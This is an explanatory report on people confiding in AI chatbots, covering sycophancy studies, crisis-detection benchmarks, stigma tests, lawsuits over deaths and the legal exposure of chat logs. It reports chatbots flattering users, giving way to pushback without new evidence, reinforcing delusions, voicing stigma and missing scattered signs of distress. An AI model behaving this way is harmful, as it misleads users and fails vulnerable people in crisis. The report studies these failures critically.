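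One possible reason for the effect is that endorsing replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. Agreement can also be hard to notice. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models' replies rarely stated outright that the user was right. One user had pretended to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years. The reply was that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Some participants described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest.

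Sycophantic advice can still move people away from their initial leanings. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made 30 kinds of decision, including moral ones. AI advice had this effect on average, although the model used flattering language and offered more considerations in favour of people's initial leanings. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect.

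The two studies are compatible. Schwardmann's result suggests that advice can contain enough useful information to outweigh its flattery, while Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval. In a private quarrel, the model also has little independent information to offer, because its only information about the man's partner is what he typed.

### Why training on approval favours agreement

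In a common method of training a language model on people's ratings, raters choose the better of two replies. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will like, and gives each reply a score. The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher scores.

If raters choose an approving reply to the man over an equally clear questioning one 55 times out of 100, the scoring model learns to score approval slightly higher. Repeated training towards higher scores can then make the language model approve far more than 55% of the time, even if nobody intends it. His partner has no say, because the ratings come from people in his position or people reading his account.

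In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of learning from users' preferences. Its strength depends on how much people prefer agreement and on whether developers reward anything else.

An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart suggests that people like agreement even when they learn less from it. According to Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and explained their thinking in more depth. The third, a popular chatbot with no special instructions, had much the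 same effects as the validating one.

Users' immediate approval can also reward replies that they would be better off without. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations found that the chatbot in rare cases undermined users' ability to make decisions, and that these users at first rated the conversations positively.

But Schwardmann found that participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, and that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time. People may want agreement more when they are asking whether they behaved badly than when they are choosing between options, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

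### Newer models and what developers have changed

Newer models still agree too readily, and the apps most people use can be worse than researchers' tests suggest. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in their consumer apps and through the interfaces developers use to connect software to a model. The study again used Reddit posts, and looked for validation, softened criticism, acceptance of the user's version of events and inconsistent moral verdicts.

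Across these measures combined, ChatGPT's rate was 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the developer interface. Claude's rates were 63.8% and 45.4%, and Gemini's were 57.4% and 47.1%. DeepSeek's rate was lower in the app (60.5%) than through the developer interface (68.3%). Companies often add their own instructions to their apps, for example to make them friendlier, but the study couldn't establish what caused the differences. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 studies had mainly used developer interfaces, so those studies may have underestimated what ordinary users encounter.

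The researchers tested for inconsistent verdicts by giving each model both sides of the same conflict in separate conversations. For example, in one conversation a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other the mother described her evening out with coworkers. The researchers counted a model as sycophantic if it told both people they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this for 43.0% of conflicts in its app and 82.3% through the developer interface. ChatGPT did it 24 percentage points more often in its app than through the developer interface.

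This is a stronger test than looking for kind words. However, the models could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault, so a model that blamed neither person would also have counted as sycophantic.

A user can make a model agree by arguing back. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and kept pressing for agreement. With ordinary instructions, the models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy tests. The most common failure was giving way to pressure without new evidence, and 94% of all failures came after the first reply. Failures were most frequent in conversations about family and friends.

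The test is deliberately hard because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that made another version of DeepSeek fail. These percentages therefore don't measure how often models give way in everyday use.

Ordinary conversations show much lower rates. In its 2026 analysis of requests for guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Users argued back in 21% of relationship conversations, more than on other subjects. Across all subjects, the rate of sycophancy was 18% when users argued back and 9% when they didn't.

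Anthropic then built artificial relationship conversations that copied the ways people push back. For each one, Claude wrote two replies, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. A reply that disagreed with the user could therefore score well even if the user would dislike it. The company also tested its next models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it improved on other subjects too.

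But Anthropic acknowledges that much else changes between models, so it can't attribute the improvement to this training. The company also used its own models to grade the results, though staff checked a small number by hand. An independent test on quarrels where both sides' accounts are available would be more convincing.

### Can a chatbot disagree without being cold?

Warmth belongs in emotional support, and bluntly telling someone they are wrong could stop them from saying more. The man has already abandoned two attempts to tell his partner, so he might also close the chat if the model's first reply called him a liar. A model that never agreed with users could take away the safety that led them to talk.

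*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), an interview study, supports part of this argument. Almost all the participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and one talked to a chatbot about grieving for their father. But another felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without dealing with the problem. They said this came across as "skipping over the issue".

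Pulipaka and colleagues tested what happens when developers ask a model only for accuracy. They counted a reply as cold if it ignored or misrepresented the feelings and circumstances the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices. The table shows how often two models failed the separate tests for sycophancy and coldness under different instructions.

| Model | Instructions | Failed on sycophancy | Failed on coldness |
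|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Asking for accuracy made both models much less sycophantic, but also colder. Asking for accuracy and warmth together removed most of the sycophancy without making the models colder. This shows that a better balance is possible, but Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined instructions to suit their own scoring rules, so the instructions may not work as well elsewhere.

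Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested warm disagreement more directly. They took replies telling Reddit users that they were in the wrong, and had language models rewrite the replies to acknowledge the user's perspective and use gentler wording while keeping the verdict. Then 200 people compared the original and rewritten replies to other people's quarrels.

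Participants preferred the rewritten replies, thought the user would be more likely to listen to these replies, and would rather have asked their writers for advice. This held even among participants who thought the user was in the wrong. Rewriting raised the quality ratings of human replies by 1.50 points on a 7-point scale but those of model replies by only 0.13, probably because models already write more gently than many Reddit users.

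The gentler replies also scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy, although they still blamed the user. Some of the validation and softened criticism that Klem and Peters counted may therefore have been politeness. Their test using both sides of a conflict avoids this problem because it records only the verdicts.

Isley and colleagues' participants were judging advice to somebody else, so they had no reason to feel hurt by it. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which a chatbot challenged 1,035 Americans on their own political views. Participants whose chatbot acknowledged their views, asked questions and paraphrased what they said became less extreme and less hostile to the other side. The experiments also included a blunt chatbot. But someone can defend an opinion on gun laws without being ashamed of it, so this is only indirect evidence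 about confessions.

Chatbots may not have to agree with people to keep their trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people rated their trust in a balanced chatbot at 5.49 on average, compared with 5.17 for one that agreed with them and 4.56 for one that opposed them. A balanced reply to the man could acknowledge his fear and his partner's confusion without siding with either of them.

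None of these experiments tested whether a blunt reply makes people stop confiding. Researchers could ask participants to describe something they are ashamed of, vary whether the chatbot's first reply is blunt, gentle but critical, or approving, and measure what participants disclose next. The researchers would also need to check whether participants later told anyone else or tried to make amends, because the approving reply might keep participants talking the longest.

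Warmth and agreement can still become linked in training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested models trained on replies that researchers had rewritten to be caring and reassuring while keeping the facts unchanged. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic. Isley and colleagues avoided this by anchoring a model to its independent judgement before making its wording more receptive. In the man's case, the model would settle whether he treated his partner fairly before deciding how gently to tell him.

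### Gentle replies from a model that stigmatises

A chatbot that rarely criticises its user can still give negative judgements of other people. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested models for such judgements using short descriptions of invented people. Some had symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, and others had only everyday worries. The researchers asked the models questions from a survey of the American public, such as whether they would work closely with the person, live next door to them or expect them to be violent.

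The researchers gave the models instructions based on guidelines for good therapy, including not to stigmatise. GPT-4o still gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time overall and 43% of the time for alcohol dependence. For Llama 3.1-405B, a larger version of Meta's model, the rates were 75% and 79%. Most models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and none showed any towards people with everyday worries. Every model always answered that it would be unwilling to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

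A model has no family or neighbours, so these answers don't describe anything it would do. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may not predict its behaviour in other situations. The answers do show that a model can produce unfavourable judgements of people with these conditions, even when it is instructed not to.

*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to eight other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1, and added conditions such as bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder. The researchers also asked the models to write out their reasoning, and worked with clinicians to identify stigma in it. The reasoning contained substantially more stigma than the final answers.

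One model was willing to have a woman with depression marry into the family because her condition was treatable. That reason implies that someone with a lasting condition might deserve rejection. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. The researchers counted even mild stigma in this comparison, and they found no cases in which a model treated mental illness as hopeless or as a moral failing. They work for BetterHelp, an online therapy company that could benefit if people distrust chatbots.

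Neither study tested whether this stigma affects the advice models give to someone who discloses such a condition. Suppose a woman with schizophrenia asks a chatbot whether to apply for a demanding job. It might praise her courage and gently suggest something less stressful. She could feel unjudged and still be unable to tell whether the suggestion came from what she had said about herself or from a stereotype about her diagnosis.

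## What happens when someone discloses a crisis?

Because they feel unjudged, people sometimes tell chatbots about urgent problems, such as thoughts of suicide, a belief that strangers are controlling their mind, or violence at home. If they have told nobody else, the chatbot's reply is the only response they get. A friend could visit that evening or call the next morning. Some companies have begun to add alerts, but otherwise a chatbot can only reply, and the person in crisis has to take any further step.

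People often keep a crisis from those best placed to help. Ramirez and colleagues interviewed 21 teenagers about self-injury. Nine were in therapy, and three of those nine had not told their therapist that they hurt themselves. The university's ethics board let the teenagers take part without a parent's consent because many teenagers who hurt themselves have not told their parents either. If a chatbot draws out a disclosure like this, it creates a new chance to help, but a poor reply may waste that chance or make things worse.

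### How many people show signs of a crisis

The most widely cited figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two percentages in the table into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The same calculation gives the third number.

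| What the conversations contained | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of these signs, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how common the signs are using a system that flags matching conversations. Some people showed more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The first row leaves out anyone who only hinted at suicide.

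These figures are weekly and don't show whether the same people appear every week. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people will include many who are suicidal or psychotic.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October 2025 percentages still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed. In November 2026, Peart, Hafner and Rocher's *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) still cited those percentages as background to its own tests.

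### Why rare events produce false alarms

Even a good detection system makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users, or 0.15%, are planning or intending suicide. The table shows the results for two invented settings. The looser one finds 90% of these people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, while the stricter one finds 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

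| Per million users | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom it finds | 1,350 | 900 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 150 | 600 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are at risk | 12% | 47% |
| Share of all users flagged | 1.13% | 0.19% |

With the looser setting, seven out of eight flagged people are not at risk. They might be novelists, worried friends or students writing essays. The stricter setting removes most of these false alarms but misses four times as many at-risk people.

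Counting flags alone would put prevalence at 1.13% with one setting and 0.19% with the other, although the true figure is 0.15% in both cases. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and says small differences in measurement can greatly change its results. It doesn't give error rates for its system, so outsiders can't tell how far off its estimates might be.

How sensitive a crisis detector should be depends on what happens after it flags a message. Many false alarms are tolerable if the only response is to show a helpline number, since this does little harm to, say, a novelist writing about a crisis. Sending the police to her house by mistake would be much worse.

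Professionals who see people in person also find it hard to judge who is in danger. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Models are better at recognising a crisis than at responding usefully. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and set criteria for a good reply to each conversation, weighted by importance. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%.

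The median model met 98.2% of the criteria for not moralising and 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% of those for pointing people to help and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. A person in crisis is therefore very unlikely to get a judgemental reply from a typical model, but could easily get one that fails to calm the situation or point them to help.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the clinicians' specified steps for getting help. Most of these conversations still offered some way to reach a person, but in 18% of them the final reply offered none, and in 5.5% no reply offered one.

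Clinicians wrote example answers that met 98.7% of the criteria, but they had the criteria in front of them, so this score doesn't show how well a clinician would do unprepared. Scores also depend on the length of replies, because a long list of suggestions can meet many criteria even though a frightened person might stop reading halfway through it.

Developers' own tests show improvement, but also setbacks. In OpenAI's automated grading in October 2025, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians found between 39% and 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

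Those results are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, describes tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation and adapts to the model's replies. On self-harm, the share of replies that complied with company policy rose from 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, then fell to 90.1% for its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The company builds these tests from cases that its models handle badly, so the 9.9% of replies that did not comply is not the rate in everyday use.

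Anthropic also reported some regressions in how its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these and other problems by changing the standing instructions its own app gives the models. People who use the same models through another company's product might not benefit from that change. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 gives mental health results comparable to those of Claude Opus 5.

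Replying well is difficult partly because experts disagree about what a good reply is. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists agreed poorly on 360 replies, because some put safety first and others cared more about keeping the person engaged or respecting their culture. A firm instruction to call a helpline might save one person but make another feel dismissed. Women who had suffered domestic abuse have described giving up on getting help after a doctor was dismissive or judgemental.

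### Signs scattered through a conversation

Many people in crisis never say so outright. Suppose the man with the credit cards spends an evening working on a repayment plan with a chatbot. He apologises for being slow and says he isn't sleeping. Later he mentions that he has stopped eating lunch, and then that he hasn't answered his brother's calls for two weeks. None of these remarks would alarm anyone on its own, but a friend who heard all three would probably put the plan aside and ask if he was all right.

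Peart and colleagues tested whether models notice such a pattern. With three mental health support workers from a London service, they wrote nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at three levels of seriousness. Each scenario used the same 21-message conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking with what was in the cupboard. The researchers put all five signs of distress in the last message of one version and spread them through the other, with one in every fifth message.

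Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond to each scenario. In the mildest depression scenario, the chatbot only had to suggest support gently. The others required more, and in the most serious the chatbot had to deal with the person's safety before finishing the task. The table shows how often the chatbot's last reply met this standard, and how often it at least suggested some support.

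| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs scattered | At least suggested support, signs scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

All six models responded more weakly when the signs were scattered, and four of them almost never met the standard. The support workers hardly changed their expectations; one accepted a weaker response in one scenario.

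Some replies fell short of the standard without ignoring the person. GPT-5.5 still suggested support in 71% of the scattered conversations, though usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 did much worse. The share of its replies that did not acknowledge distress rose from 1% to 57%.

The test scored only the last reply, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor ten messages earlier could fail for not repeating the advice. It also ran the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies add to their apps. A Claude model did the scoring and might have favoured the other Claude models, but its scores closely matched those of one of the researchers, who scored 80 replies without knowing which version each came from.

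OpenAI has since reported significant gains over earlier models on this kind of problem. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which someone's intent to harm themselves or others becomes clear only over the whole conversation. Peart and colleagues finished their tests in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so their results can't confirm these gains.

They suggest two untested explanations for why models respond weakly to scattered signs. Developers may have concentrated on explicit statements about suicide, which are easier to write rules for and which recent laws in California and New York cover. Models may also differ in how they weigh a user's welfare against the task. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to protect the user's interests, whereas OpenAI told its models never to override what the user had asked for.

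### Long conversations

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that after many messages ChatGPT might give an answer that violates its safeguards. That is worrying because the people most attached to a chatbot are likely to have the longest conversations with it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

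Both versions in the experiment with scattered signs had 21 messages, so it doesn't test the effect of conversation length. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment that does. Researchers inserted suicidal statements into transcripts of real therapy sessions, after as many as 200 turns, and models flagged the statements less reliably the later they appeared.

In *DistressBench*, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several messages and 74.2% on single messages. This gap is weaker evidence because the two sets contained different conversations, and nearly all the longer ones had just three user messages. Real conversations can run to thousands of messages over several weeks, and no test described here is nearly that long.

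### Delusions that a chatbot reinforces

Psychosis changes what people believe and perceive. Someone who thinks that aircraft are following them may not tell their family for fear of being called mad, and may tell a chatbot instead. If the chatbot agrees, as models often do when users describe their quarrels with other people, it confirms the delusion for someone who trusts no other listener.

Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people deliberately tried to make a small Google model behave badly. The model reinforced psychotic beliefs in ten of them. Because the testers were trying to provoke bad behavior, the result doesn't show how often this happens to people who are ill.

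A chatbot can also contradict a delusion kindly. OpenAI published an example in which a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but tells them that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It also tells them that they are not being judged, offers ways to calm down, and asks whether they could talk to a doctor or a friend. However, OpenAI chose this example to show what it wants its models to do.

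It is much harder to show that a chatbot made someone psychotic or worsened their illness. Mania often brings grand ideas, extra energy and less need for sleep, so someone entering a manic episode may well talk to a chatbot all night about a great discovery. Their family would later find hundreds of pages of conversation from the weeks before the breakdown. The conversations might have caused the illness or been a symptom of it, and each could have made the other worse.

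A transcript can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. Case reports have the same weakness, and doctors are more likely to write one when a chatbot seems to have played a part. OpenAI's 0.07% figure doesn't show how many of those users were ill before they started using ChatGPT. To find out whether chatbots contribute to psychosis, researchers would need to follow people at risk of it, record their symptoms before and after they start using a chatbot, and compare them with similar people who don't use one.

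### Lawsuits over deaths

In August 2025, a Californian couple filed a wrongful-death claim, *Raine v. OpenAI*, over their 16-year-old son. They allege that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. Both accounts of ChatGPT's behavior could be true, since a chatbot could urge someone to get help in one message and harm them in another. As of late 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to his death.

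Families have also sued Character.AI and Google over teenagers' suicides. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle several of these cases, which would end them without a court deciding who was at fault. In one case against Character.AI, a judge declined to rule that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The decision removed an early obstacle for the plaintiffs but did not determine whether the company was liable.

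More lawsuits against OpenAI followed. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man with bipolar disorder who claims that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing OpenAI, announced further suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. All of these claims are allegations.

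Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that by mid-October, Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints in California, and the state's courts had combined many of them into a single proceeding. Florida filed its own suit in June, and the attorneys general of eight other states filed theirs on 14 October.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include the products failing to discourage suicide and encouraging delusions. A state might win such a case by showing that the safety claims misled people. The families have to prove that the chatbot helped cause a particular death, which is harder when the person was already in distress.

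### People who say a chatbot helped

Peart and colleagues describe a survey of 2,000 British adults that the charity Mental Health UK commissioned in late 2025. Of the respondents, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or well-being. Among those users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

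About 150 of the 2,000 people said a chatbot had helped them avoid a crisis, and about 80 reported harmful information from one. The two groups may overlap, and people can be wrong about either effect. For example, someone who felt desperate at midnight and better by morning might have recovered without the chatbot.

Surveys also can't reach people who died, and people in the worst distress are unlikely to answer, so survey results may make chatbots look safer than they are. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline have no reason to sue.

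Perry's small survey found that some users went on to find professional help, though most of the problems they had first discussed with AI may not have been crises. The teenagers Ramirez and colleagues interviewed valued ChatGPT for being private and immediate, but complained of inaccurate or generic answers.

Many people who turn to a chatbot face a long wait for other support. In the Mental Health UK survey, 24% of chatbot users said long waits were a reason they turned to one, and the same share said they were uncomfortable talking to friends or family. In a separate survey of more than 14,000 people who used NHS community mental health services, 42% said their mental health had got worse while they waited for care.

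## Who else can see what people tell a chatbot?

A conversation with a chatbot leaves a written record, unlike a chat with a friend over a drink. Company staff and contractors can sometimes read that record, and so can an employer, the police or an opponent in a lawsuit. It's unlikely that any of them will read a particular message, but users can't judge the risk by how private the conversation feels.

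### The path of one message

If the man with the credit cards lives in Britain and typed his story into a free ChatGPT account, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, applies to him.

OpenAI stores a user's messages with their account, along with their name, contact details, IP address, device and rough location. It can't avoid handling the text, because its model has to process a message to answer it. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* contrasts this with Signal, a messaging app whose operator cannot read users' messages.

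The conversation stays in his account until he deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, unless the company has a legal or security reason to keep it or has already separated it from his account for use in training. A Temporary Chat would not appear in his history, but OpenAI could still hold it for up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons.

OpenAI also monitors conversations for misuse. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, describe how software flags signs of danger to human reviewers, who report a user to the police if they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Credit card debt would not meet that standard, but OpenAI did contact the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. He had also been sending her anonymous messages, and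 he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

It is less clear how many ordinary conversations other people read. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI's privacy policy does allow it to give personal data to outside firms that work on its instructions, including firms that provide safety services. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a different privacy suit, arguing that the user had agreed to terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties".

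OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Training doesn't store the man's story where another user could look it up, but models occasionally reproduce fragments of their training text. A passage that appears only once is much less likely to be reproduced than one that appears many times.

Memory and advertising could expose him at home. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets users decide whether ChatGPT carries details from one conversation to another. If he leaves this on and his partner uses his laptop to plan a holiday, ChatGPT might suggest somewhere cheap because of his debts. OpenAI also shows ads on free accounts and its Go plan. In Europe, it uses past chats to personalise ads only if the user consents, but even ads that aren't personalised depend on the current conversation.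 Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

If he had used a work account, his employer's administrators could have read the conversation. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. That is a sensible precaution, but the teenagers who told Ramirez and colleagues that they hid self-injury from adults might not expect it.

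These rules change often. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks them, recorded another revision to OpenAI's privacy policy on 11 September. The revision added details about collecting users' ad history.

### Companion apps and health services

A companion app's messages follow much the same path, under the app's own policy, but the user seems to be talking to a character. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporation?* (2026), a research brief from Purdue University, describes how companion users manage privacy across two boundaries, one emotional and one institutional. It warns that humanlike design can blur the distinction between intimacy with a companion and surveillance by a company. A woman might tell her companion about an affair because she trusts the character, without considering whether she trusts the business that runs it. She may also be reluctant to delete the record, because the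 companion would then forget her.

More people may read conversations with a health service's chatbot than conversations with ChatGPT, as was the case with Therabot during its trial. But if an American clinic or insurer provides the chatbot, the health privacy law HIPAA normally limits what that organization and its contractors can do with the record.

Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information, so the same symptoms can be legally protected in a clinic's system but not in ChatGPT. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use language models for their mental health, calls the sense of privacy that attracts many of them "illusory," partly for this reason. An app marketed only for wellness may also fall outside HIPAA.

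### Why a therapist's notes are harder to obtain

Confidentiality is a professional's duty not to repeat what a client says. Privilege is a stronger protection that lets the client keep those words out of court, even when they are relevant to the case.

In 1996, in Jaffee v. Redmond, the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts. It reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that patients would say less if they expected their words to be disclosed in court, so refusing the privilege would gain courts little evidence. Confidentiality in therapy still has limits. A therapist may have to act if a client threatens somebody, and English courts can order a therapist to hand over notes.

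The Supreme Court's reasoning could apply to people who confide in chatbots, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for a similar privilege. But the existing privilege covers licensed professionals, and the first American court to rule on a related question ruled against the user.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Claude to work on his defence after learning he was under investigation for fraud. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these conversations when it searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the documents, and noted that nobody in the case had found an earlier decision on the issue, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026).

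Rakoff held that the conversations were not confidential, as O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) explains. A separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit didn't apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that this reasoning extends to some business versions of chatbots.

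One trial court's ruling does not bind others, and courts have differed over protecting AI conversations, according to Particle.news' *SDNY Ruling Declares Public AI Exchanges Not Privileged as Courts Diverge*. Heppner's case concerned lawyers, not therapists, but someone who claimed a therapist's privilege for a conversation with ChatGPT would face the same objections, that no licensed professional took part and that the company's terms allow disclosure. Laura Abelson, a law professor, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to treat such conversations as privileged without regulation.

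Conversations with friends and relatives aren't privileged either. A court could make the man's brother repeat what the man told him. But the brother would have to rely on memory, while OpenAI has the man's exact words and the time he sent them.

### Chat logs in court

Police and lawyers who obtain a conversation often get it from the user's own phone or computer. The Washington Post found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. The number of investigations that used them is probably higher, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect.

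In one of these cases, a Missouri student let police search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT, at about 3:47 a.m., whether anyone could know that he had smashed up several cars. He later pleaded guilty. A defence lawyer told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree to such searches, although in the United States they can generally refuse unless the police have a warrant.

A person can also lose privacy by suing someone else. A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their apps had caused addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers put his conversations with ChatGPT into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a settlement. A company accused of damaging someone's mental health has an obvious reason to search that person's chatbot conversations for other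 causes.

Some court orders have covered people with no connection to the case. In a copyright lawsuit led by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected more than 400 million users and lasted until September. In January 2026, another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with names and other identifying details removed. Someone who mentioned their town, employer and a rare illness may still be identifiable without their name.

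The most recent ruling concerns the 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the killer's ChatGPT conversations, with narrow exceptions such as advice about weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The release is due on 8 December. The judge refused to redact possible sexual content, because a central issue is how ChatGPT replied to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health.

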